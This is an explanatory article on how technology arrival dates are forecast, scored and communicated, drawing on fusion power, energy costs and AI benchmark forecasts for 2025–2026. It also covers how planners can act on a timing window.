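Fusion plants would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun. People have been forecasting dates for the first plant since the 1950s, but none sells electricity yet.

In 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration made one of the more careful early forecasts of fusion power. It estimated when a demonstration plant would be built under each of five funding plans: 1990 under the most expensive, 1993, 1998 and 2005 under the next three, and possibly never under the cheapest. Congress never funded the faster plans, so their dates were never tested, though people often cite fusion's missed dates as proof that its forecasters were hopeless.

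ITER, the international fusion experiment under construction in southern France, shows how dates slip on a project that governments did fund. Its managers have repeatedly replaced the date for starting experiments:

| Year of plan | Planned start | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years |

Eighteen years after the first plan, the planned wait for ITER to start was as long as it had been at the beginning. This comparison slightly understates the progress in the last plan, under which the machine would start in a more complete state. If a forecaster began with a 50% chance that ITER would keep to a plan and applied the Open Philanthropy update rule to the three missed dates, the chance of meeting the fourth would be 20%. This method is crude, since the project's managers may have learned from the earlier delays,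 but it turns a record of missed dates into a probability. ITER will not supply electricity even if it starts on time.

Private companies promise results sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinout, first set 2025 as the date for its SPARC machine to produce more energy than it takes to heat the fuel, then moved the date to 2027. Helion said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but the machine only started running around the end of that year. Helion has also agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant planned for 2028.

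The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has surveyed fusion companies every year since 2021. Most expect the first fusion plant to supply a grid in the 2030s. These companies know the technology well, but they also need investors, and would have trouble raising money if they expected to succeed in 2060. In 2021, a US National Academies report recommended that the government and industry aim for a pilot plant between 2035 and 2040. The report attached no probability to that range.

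### A spread of opinions and a probability interval

If every company in a fusion survey names a year from 2032 to 2038, the range covers only the companies' best guesses. It leaves out each company's own uncertainty, so it is not a forecast that the first plant will arrive in those years.

Suppose seven companies each name a different year from 2032 to 2038, and each year is the median of that company's own lognormal forecast, made at the start of 2027. Each company thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the wait will be between half and double its best guess. Averaging the seven forecasts gives these probabilities:

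| First plant arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2032 | 25% |
| 2032–2038 | 44% |
| After 2038 | 31% |

The range includes every company's best guess, but the event is more likely to fall outside it than inside. If all seven had named 2035, the range would have shrunk to a single year without any of them becoming more certain. Likewise, 70% of companies expecting a plant by 2035 doesn't mean there is a 70% chance of one, because they could all be making the same mistake.

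The published ranges differ on this point and in how precisely they define the event:

| Forecast | Event | Dates | What the numbers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Institute | RSA-2048 broken within 24 hours | Next 10 and 15 years | Average probabilities of 28–49% and 51–70% |
| Project Eleven | A quantum computer that can break common encryption | 2030 to 2042 | Scenarios |
| Epoch AI | One training set equals the stock of public human text | 2026 to 2032 | An 80% interval |
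| Fusion companies | A first plant supplies a grid | Mostly the 2030s | A spread of best guesses |
| National Academies | A pilot plant produces net electricity | 2035 to 2040 | A goal |

Only Epoch's range is already a timing window, but a reader can derive one from the quantum survey by subtracting one probability from another. The survey's averages imply a roughly 21–23% chance that the machine arrives between ten and fifteen years after the survey, although the underlying answers are too coarse to support that much precision.

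Epoch's event would be the hardest of these to check, because it depends on a private training set and on an estimate of the usable web that could be wrong by a factor of three. Anyone will be able to see when a fusion plant supplies a grid, but the fusion companies haven't given a probability to compare with the result.

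## How accurate have ranges been, and how are they scored?

Scoring rules penalize wide timing windows, which answers the common objection that a wide enough window can never be wrong. If reviewers only counted hits, someone who says fusion power will arrive between 2030 and 2130 would have a large advantage over someone who names 2034. A forecaster could even look perfectly calibrated by giving ten 80% intervals, eight of them a thousand years wide and two so narrow that they will almost certainly miss.

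### Charging for width

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to do this for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, and the same method works for dates. The interval score is

score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the interval,

where α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the interval. The distance is zero for a hit, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each year by which the event misses the interval costs 10 points.

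| Event arrives in | Score for 2027 to 2031 | Score for 2026 to 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4 | 20 |
| 2034 | 4 + 3 × 10 = 34 | 20 |

The wide window contained the actual date both times, but it scored better only when the narrow window missed by a lot. If the narrow window is too early, it scores worse than the wide one only when it misses by more than 1.6 years.

The factor of 10 rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Making the late end of an interval a year later adds one penalty point for certain and removes ten if the event comes later still. This improves the expected score only if the chance of a later arrival is above 10%, so forecasters do best by setting the late end at the date by which they believe the event has a 90% chance of happening. By the same reasoning, they should set the early end at the date by which they believe it has a 10% chance.

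The invented lognormal forecast, with its median wait of four years, shows how much a forecaster loses by reporting something else. These are the average scores if the forecast is correct:

| Interval reported as 80% | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2 to 8 years | 29 |
| 0.2 to 9.3 years (the shortest 80% interval) | 28 |
| 1.1 to 14.4 years (the 10% to 90% dates) | 25 |
| 0 to 30 years | 34 |

Real forecasts can be compared in the same way before anyone knows the outcome. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval for Automated Coder was a little over three years wide, and Eli Lifland's was about 43 years wide. Kokotajlo's interval ended in April 2030, and it will get the better score unless the milestone arrives after about April 2034.

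### Scoring the whole forecast

An interval score ignores where in the interval the event fell. Two other scores use the whole arrival distribution. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it punishes confident mistakes severely, and a forecaster who gave the outcome no chance at all scores minus infinity. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

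CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast chance of arrival by date x, y is the actual date, and the second term is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. It measures the gap between the forecast curve and the curve of someone who knew the date all along. Unlike the logarithmic score, it gives credit for being close. When the forecast is a single date, the CRPS is just the number of years by which it was wrong, so it can compare a bare year with a full distribution. If the lognormal forecast is correct, the full curve scores 3.4 on average, while the median alone scores 4.5.

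Giving full credit for near misses is riskier, because it can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Bracher and colleagues describe a US flu forecasting challenge that scored forecasters on all the probability they placed within a set distance of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks 2029, 2030 and 2031 are equally likely, and the rules count any probability placed within a year of the outcome. Putting 100% on 2030 then earns a perfect score in all three cases, even though the forecaster thinks the other two years are just as likely.

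Bracher and colleagues note that scores for distant events vary more and can dominate an average, so a reviewer should also report scores separately for each forecast length. Otherwise, one fusion forecast that missed by thirty years could outweigh dozens of good forecasts about next year's AI models.

### When the event hasn't happened

A forecast can be scored before its event happens. For example, if the event hasn't happened by January 2034, an 80% interval from January 2027 to January 2031 has a score of at least 34, and that minimum rises by 10 for each further year without the event.

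One can also calculate the CRPS only up to today's date. Until the event happens, the correct curve is zero, so the score so far is the square of the forecast chance that the event would have happened by each date, summed over the time that has passed. After three years with no event, a lognormal forecast with a median wait of four years scores 0.13, and one with a median of two years scores 0.51. Stopping at a fixed date also makes it possible to score a forecast that includes "never", whose CRPS would otherwise be infinite if the event never came.

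These early results always favor forecasts of long waits. If the event arrives the next day, the full scores become about 1.2 for the four-year forecast and 0.7 for the two-year one, so the two-year forecast, which had been behind, ends up ahead.

Reviews of milestones that have already happened have the opposite bias. A calibrated forecaster might predict a hundred unrelated milestones, each with a median wait of four years. After two years, about 24 would have arrived, all before their median dates. A reviewer who looked only at those would conclude that the forecaster always expects progress to be too slow. Asking about a quantity on a date chosen in advance, such as the best score on a test at the end of the year, is safer because the question resolves on that date however fast progress is.

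### Intervals in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested intervals mostly on general knowledge, because they can check the answers immediately. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for low and high estimates of facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People were supposed to be, say, 80% sure that the answer was between the two, but their intervals contained it much less often. Inconsistent widths caused some of the problem, but the main cause was that the intervals were too narrow for what people knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

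The accuracy of ranges depends a lot on how the question is asked. A post co-written by Mandelkern cites a study in which 80% intervals contained the answer 39% of the time when people gave a range directly. When people instead gave one number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, which is logically the same request, the intervals contained the answer 57% of the time. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study of experts that did better still by asking first for realistic limits and a best guess, and then for the expert's confidence in the range.

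The last column below is a rough calculation, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve around the middle of the interval.

| How people gave the interval | Stated probability | Hit rate | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range | 80% | 39% | 2.5 times |
| Two separate limits | 80% | 57% | 1.6 times |
| Limits and best guess, then confidence | 80% | 68% | 1.3 times |

When a forecast date has a long right tail, the interval should be widened by scaling each end's ratio to the median, not by adding the same number of years to each side. If a forecaster gives an 80% interval of two to eight years around a median of four, and is as overconfident as the people in the first row, a calibrated interval would run from about eight months to nearly 23 years, with most of the added time at the late end.

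Expertise doesn't seem to reduce this overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in another paper titled *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and university students about both the technology industry and the students' university. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it. These effects canceled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts would probably have had better interval scores, though, because their intervals were narrower and missed no more often.

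Forecasting a date is quite different from answering a quiz about balloons, because the quiz answers already exist and the person might have forgotten them, while nobody knows the date of an event in 2035. Soll and Klayman mention that people are much less overconfident when they choose between two possible answers, so the way people produce intervals must be part of the problem.

### What wind and solar costs did to the ranges

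Few technology forecasts with stated probabilities are old enough to check against actual outcomes. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) found six energy technologies for which they could compare forecasts with actual costs in 2019. One set of forecasts consisted of experts' ranges for future costs. Meng and colleagues produced the other set with four simple models that extended past trends, using only data from before each forecast's starting date. The models related cost either to time, as in Moore's law, or to the total amount built, as in Wright's law.

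According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts for 2030. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which suggests the same overconfidence as in the laboratory.

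But both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall, with median forecasts above the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably due to a change across the whole energy sector, as governments supported clean energy and markets grew. If so, the errors shared a cause, and the six technologies are closer to one test than to six separate ones. The forecasts also extended no more than ten years ahead, so they provide little evidence about a range fifty years wide.

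Experts can become much more optimistic after such a surprise. Wind-power experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted in 2015. If the 2015 ranges had properly reflected experts' uncertainty, few of them should have needed such a large revision.

Experts may be more useful when they answer questions they know something about. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each part needs customizing for the site, instead of forecasting costs. Analysts then use those ratings to choose a range of learning rates from comparable technologies. When the method's developers checked it against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. They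 ran this check after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast.

### Always twenty years away

The longest record of AI forecasts contains almost no ranges. It consists of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from around 1950, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed in 2012. More than a third put the arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and recent predictions were much like older ones that had already failed.

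Repeated forecasts that a technology is twenty years away don't prove that anyone reasoned badly. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, a forecaster might give it the same chance of being solved every year. At a constant hazard rate of about 3.4% a year, the median wait is twenty years, whether the forecaster starts in 1960 or 2000. Someone who had held that view since 1960 would have given a 10% chance of reaching the end of 2026 without human-level AI. That outcome would count against the forecaster, but not decisively.

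If people had given 15 to 25 years as an 80% interval, the scores would have been much worse. Suppose a forecaster gave that interval at the start of every decade from 1960 to 2010, and human-level AI arrives in 2030. The 1960 forecast, which covered 1975 to 1985, would score 460. The 2010 forecast would contain the date and score 10, but the average of all six would be 218. An interval from one to 100 years ahead would have scored 99 every time, so in this example an interval that looks too wide to be useful would have scored much better on average than the narrow one.

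Armstrong and Sotala's data can't show how many forecasters were that confident. The data are public statements that researchers happened to find, so people with striking views may be overrepresented. Many statements were vague, and someone had to decide which date to record and whether the event counted as human-level AI. A person who wrote "perhaps in twenty years" in 1970, and privately gave it a 30% chance, would be recorded only as having predicted 1990, which turned out to be wrong. The more recent predictions can't be judged yet, because a 25-year forecast made in 2012 runs until 2037.

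### Seven questions about 2025

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. So far, the best evidence on accuracy comes from questions about the next year or two, whose answers are now known. Forecasters answering these questions estimate a quantity on a fixed date, which is different from estimating when a milestone will arrive.

At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. On each question, people could add an 80% interval. Epoch AI compared the answers with what happened:

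| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |
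| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

(Epoch raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing, and the share of intervals may be for the earlier figure.)

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, which is close to 80% and far better than people do in laboratories. However, only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. The intervals also cover just seven outcomes, so slightly faster revenue growth would have turned dozens of hits into misses.

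The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. The record was 2% when the survey began, and then OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result, and those made afterwards were somewhat above it.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Respondents expected about half the actual revenue, even though they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. The survey's baseline for OpenAI was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a current figure and the faster of the growth rates people mentioned would still have given only $19.2 billion. The companies' combined revenue rate grew 4.8 times in a year.

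Three questions with yes-or-no answers are harder to interpret. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to create biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three happened. A standard score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The median forecasts have an average score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI stopped rating it.

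People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the AI research benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore little help in deciding whose AGI dates to believe.

### What 2026 did to the forecasts

Forecasts for 2026 have done worse. Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and reviewed his own forecasts in October 2026. Three were inside his stated intervals and two were outside:

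| Forecast | Todd's median | What had happened by October 2026 | Inside his interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | – | 5.7% | Yes |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track | Probably |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion a year | Possibly lower than forecast | Probably |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% | No, too slow |
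| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | No, too slow |

Three hits out of five is consistent with good calibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave five unrelated 80% intervals would get three or fewer hits about a quarter of the time. But two of Todd's three hits were for dates that hadn't come yet, while both misses were already certain. A reviewer in October can tell if AI has already beaten a forecast for December, but has to wait until December to tell if it has fallen short.

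The size of the misses is more informative than their number. On FrontierMath, AI came within three percentage points of the level Todd expected for 2030, and Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. Todd reports a score of 53%, which may include easier problems but suggests that many of those forecasts will be too low.

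The panel's error came from expecting the 80% time horizon to grow at its older, slower pace. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts are medians without intervals, so a higher result won't show that anyone's range was wrong. But going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is the older pace. Doubling every four months, closer to the recent pace, gives a little more than six hours, about what Todd had forecast.

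A panel's combined range would probably have included more of these outcomes than its members' individual ranges did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. If the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, a typical member's range is about 30% narrower than one that includes both sources of variation.

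Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier tournament, which the same institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants, both superforecasters and subject experts, made forecasts about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI performance on three standard tests, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general academic knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts).

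Some recent forecasts were too fast, and others were about right. The 2025 survey overestimated both progress on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd suggests reading "in six months" as six to eighteen months when the leaders of AI companies say it. *AI 2027* has been too fast overall but too slow on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company's annualized revenue would be $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

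### A one-in-25 surprise

The clearest recent miss came from the AI Futures Model, which was built to allow for fast progress. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 times or more. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's November report, which is above the top of even that version's 90% interval.

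The outcome here is itself an estimate. If AI's share of the acceleration is the same throughout METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, AI's contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. At the low end, the model's error would have been much smaller, or zero.

Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also looked for faults in the model, but described that analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusions.

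Filtering makes sense if the model is sound and merely had unlucky inputs, but a result this unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had 75% confidence in the model, which gave the result a 4% chance, and 25% in a broader alternative, which gave it a 20% chance. After seeing the result, the forecaster should have only 37.5% confidence in the model and 62.5% in the alternative, so forecasts for later dates should rely mostly on the alternative.

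### Many misses, one cause

FrontierMath scores, competitive programming, time horizons, revenue and the speedup at Anthropic all came in above most forecasts. These misses had much the same cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that this would last. Todd says that many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that he gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration. Better models raise test scores, attract paying customers and help with research, so anyone who underestimated the models was likely to underestimate all five.

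A simple formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ between any two, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth fewer than two. However many forecasts there are, at that correlation they can never be worth more than two, so adding another benchmark to the survey hardly helps. Waiting for a different period of AI progress would help more.

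The shared cause also affects how a forecaster should correct the mistake. Most misses were too slow, so the obvious remedy is to move the median to a faster trend. If misses had fallen on both sides, the remedy would be wider intervals. Todd moved to a faster trend by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate. But if progress slows, everyone who made that change will be too early on all the same questions.

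## How should a window be stated and used in planning?

A well-calibrated window is useful only if readers understand it and planners can base decisions on it. Many forecasters are tempted to quote a single year because they think people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty, but experiments suggest that the effect on trust depends on how they express the uncertainty.

### Does a range cost trust?

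*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which 4,249 people read short news-style texts about statistics. Some read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

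The table shows the pooled effects in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

| Uncertainty given as | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range around the figure | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying that the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The average reader who saw a range still had more trust in the number than about 44% of the people who saw the bare figure. The average reader of the vague sentence had more trust than only 29% of them.

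The same researchers also tested a range in a story about unemployment on the live BBC News website. Readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%. The range did not significantly change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

These statistics all describe the present, and people might react differently to a forecast. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 2,309 British adults a figure for daily COVID-19 deaths, either for the past week or for the coming one. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Adding the range didn't significantly lower trust in the number or its source, but the vague sentence again lowered trust in the number. However, an earlier COVID study that Kerr and colleagues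 cite found that people trusted scientists less when a forecast of deaths was given as a range. A forecast for next week is very different from one that runs from 2028 to 2041, so the results may not carry over to AI.

A version of the experiment with a much wider range gives a reason to state the median along with the window. Official figures showed that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers who saw both the central figure and the range trusted the number about as much as those who saw only the central figure, but trust fell significantly among readers who saw the range alone.

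### How readers fill in a range

A range doesn't show which of its values are most likely, so readers have to guess. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found in *At Home on the Range?* that these guesses vary widely. According to the European *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people in these studies split fairly evenly between thinking that every value was equally likely and thinking that the middle was most likely, while a few thought the ends were most likely.

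Readers commonly assume that arrival dates have a flat or bell-shaped distribution, and both assumptions are wrong. In the invented lognormal forecast, the 80% interval runs from February 2028 to May 2041. A reader who assumes either shape will put the chance of arrival by October 2034 at 50%, when it is actually about 75%. The forecast's median is nearly four years earlier.

Some readers focus on one end of a range. In an early study described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give one person in a million cancer, but that the risk could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct. That number was also the most alarming, whereas the alarming end of a timing window is usually the earliest date, so it is unclear which end such readers would choose.

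Wide ranges also seem less certain than narrow ones. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely*, showed people forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. For example, one team expected temperatures to rise by 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other by 2.2 to 5.4°C. The wider range must be at least as likely to contain the outcome, since it includes all of the narrower one. Yet only about 40% of people chose the wide range when asked which was more certain to be correct. Readers may therefore think that Kokotajlo's three-year interval for Automated Coder is more certain than Lifland's 43-year one, although both men gave theirs an 80% chance.

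How people react to a wide window depends partly on what they think the range describes. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that a wide range for the price of a flight can show that someone knows the market, while a wide range for the distance to the destination shows that they don't know the distance. A milestone has only one arrival date, so a wide window probably sounds more like ignorance. A forecaster can reduce this problem by explaining why the window is wide, for example because they are unsure whether current methods will stall.

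### Edges and vague words

After the event, people tend to judge a range by its edges. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 people about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance of 4–7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance of 2–9 km. Both forecasts could describe the same distribution. The flood then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on which version people read. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), people rated the first geologist 3.2 on average and the second 6.1.

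A 50% window should miss half the time, but many people will call each miss a mistake, so 80% is a safer choice for a public forecast. The forecaster should also state the chance that the event comes before the window and the chance that it comes after. Going above 80% can mislead readers in a different way. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that when rainfall intervals left only a small chance outside, people more often imagined a distribution that was too spread out or completely flat.

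Ranges may still protect a forecaster's reputation better than single numbers do. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) found that people looking back on mock intelligence forecasts tended to assign less blame and more credibility when the forecast had used a range. These were probability ranges, such as 30–50%, so the result is only indirect evidence about date ranges.

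Replacing numbers with words such as "likely" makes a forecast less clear, because people interpret the words so differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

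The word "can" poses a different problem, because when Teigen and colleagues used it to describe the top of a range, people thought that outcomes both below and above that value fitted the forecast. Someone who writes that AGI "can arrive as late as 2041" has therefore said very little that anyone could check.

In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) found that labelling uncertainty "high" or "low" usefully drew attention to it, but that some people then gave the label too much weight and made choices that didn't fit their own values. People answered questions about specific outcomes better when they had numerical ranges.

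### One date, two dates, three dates or a graph

Here are four ways to state the invented forecast:

| Form | The forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Median alone | 50% by the start of 2031 | No sign of how wide the forecast is |
| Two dates | 20% by September 2028, 80% by April 2036 | A reader who takes the midpoint will guess mid-2032, a year and a half after the median |
| Three dates | 10% by February 2028, 50% by the start of 2031, 90% by May 2041 | Too long for most headlines |
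| Graph | The whole curve | Takes space, and readers may fix on the peak in June 2028, although the chance of arrival by then is only 16% |

Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, brought the two-date form to a wider audience by quoting Adamczewski's analysis of the AI Impacts survey, which put the 20% date at 2048 and the 80% date at 2103. Grilo also offered a bet to anyone whose timelines were much shorter than the median expert's.

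Adamczewski suggests texts of three lengths. The middle version gives the two dates with their probabilities. The longest also describes how much the experts disagree; the middle half of them gave full automation by 2103 anywhere from a 25% to a 100% chance. The shortest, which he offers only for when even greater simplicity is needed, calls full automation "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This omits the 60% probability, so a reader could easily think that arrival in 2045 would prove the experts wrong, even though the forecast gives a 20% chance of arrival before 2048.

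Two dates are clearly better than one, but they can't correct for choices made earlier in the analysis. The word "longer" in Grilo's title comes from how Adamczewski combined the answers. With the original 20% date for tasks, 2031, the same sentence would sound far more urgent.

Three dates are usually best when there is room for a full sentence, because the median prevents the midpoint error and the outer dates show the long tail. A graph is a good addition, especially if it shows the cumulative chance of arrival instead of the chance in each year, because readers can then read off any percentile they need and there is no peak to distract them.

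### A model statement

A complete statement also needs the milestone, the conditions and the date of the forecast. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for Automated Coder could be written like this:

As of August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that by November 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He gives an 80% chance that this point comes between January 2027 and April 2030, a 10% chance that it comes earlier, and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. The forecast assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

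This takes about 80 words, which is short enough for a news story. The words "or never" are needed because not all of the remaining 10% falls in the 2030s. The first four words are also needed, because the group published new forecasts three months later. A headline has room for at most two of the dates, such as "even odds by November 2027, 90% by April 2030".

A government that could slow or speed up AI needs more than one such statement. Sarma and colleagues note that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking how the timeline would move under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. In the example, that would mean a second set of dates for a world in which governments slow AI down.

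### One forecast, two deadlines

Planners who accept the same forecast may need different dates. Suppose a government must finish two projects before the milestone in the invented forecast: a laboratory that tests AI for dangerous abilities, and a retraining program for people who lose their jobs. Each project costs $10 million for every year it is ready early. Every year it is late costs $90 million for the laboratory, because dangerous systems go untested, and $10 million for the retraining program.

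| Project | Cost per year early | Cost per year late | Average cost if ready by the 10% date (February 2028) | Average cost if ready by the 50% date (start of 2031) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | $10 million | $90 million | $59 million | $121 million |
| Retraining program | $10 million | $10 million | $56 million | $45 million |

The government should aim to have the laboratory ready by February 2028 and the retraining program by the start of 2031. Using the median date for both would double the expected cost of the laboratory. Using the 10% date for both would make the retraining program about a quarter more expensive.

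The harms of acting early are easy to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that large companies can afford to follow and startups can't, barriers to open-source development, and research that people never begin. Nobody can count the inventions that a premature rule prevented. A planner who argues that the possible catastrophe outweighs all these harms could use the same argument to justify almost any amount of spending.

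Both dates in the table are deadlines for being ready, so work has to start earlier by the time it takes to complete, as in Mosca's inequality for encryption. If the laboratory takes three years to build and the government starts in January 2027, it will open in January 2030, nearly two years after the 10% date, and there is a 39% chance that the milestone will arrive first. The government should still start immediately, but it should also look for a smaller project it can finish in a year, such as paying an existing organization to run the most urgent tests.

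### Hedging early without giving up on late

In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more against AI arriving early, when the world will be least prepared. He says they should give short timelines somewhat more weight than the probabilities alone would justify. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it.

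Ord worries about the neglect of work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book. But a book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord gives transformative AI roughly a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Some slow projects also grow a great deal. Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

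Long timelines affect what to work on as well as how long to spend on it. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies may be different, China may have built its own advanced chip industry, and voters may feel much more strongly about AI. Ord therefore advises people to be less attached to plans that depend on today's companies and politicians, and to avoid statements that will discredit them if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive.

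A commenter on the essay agreed that forecasts should be broad but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter said work has more leverage there because fewer people are doing it, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. They gave a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, but thought work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI comes early.

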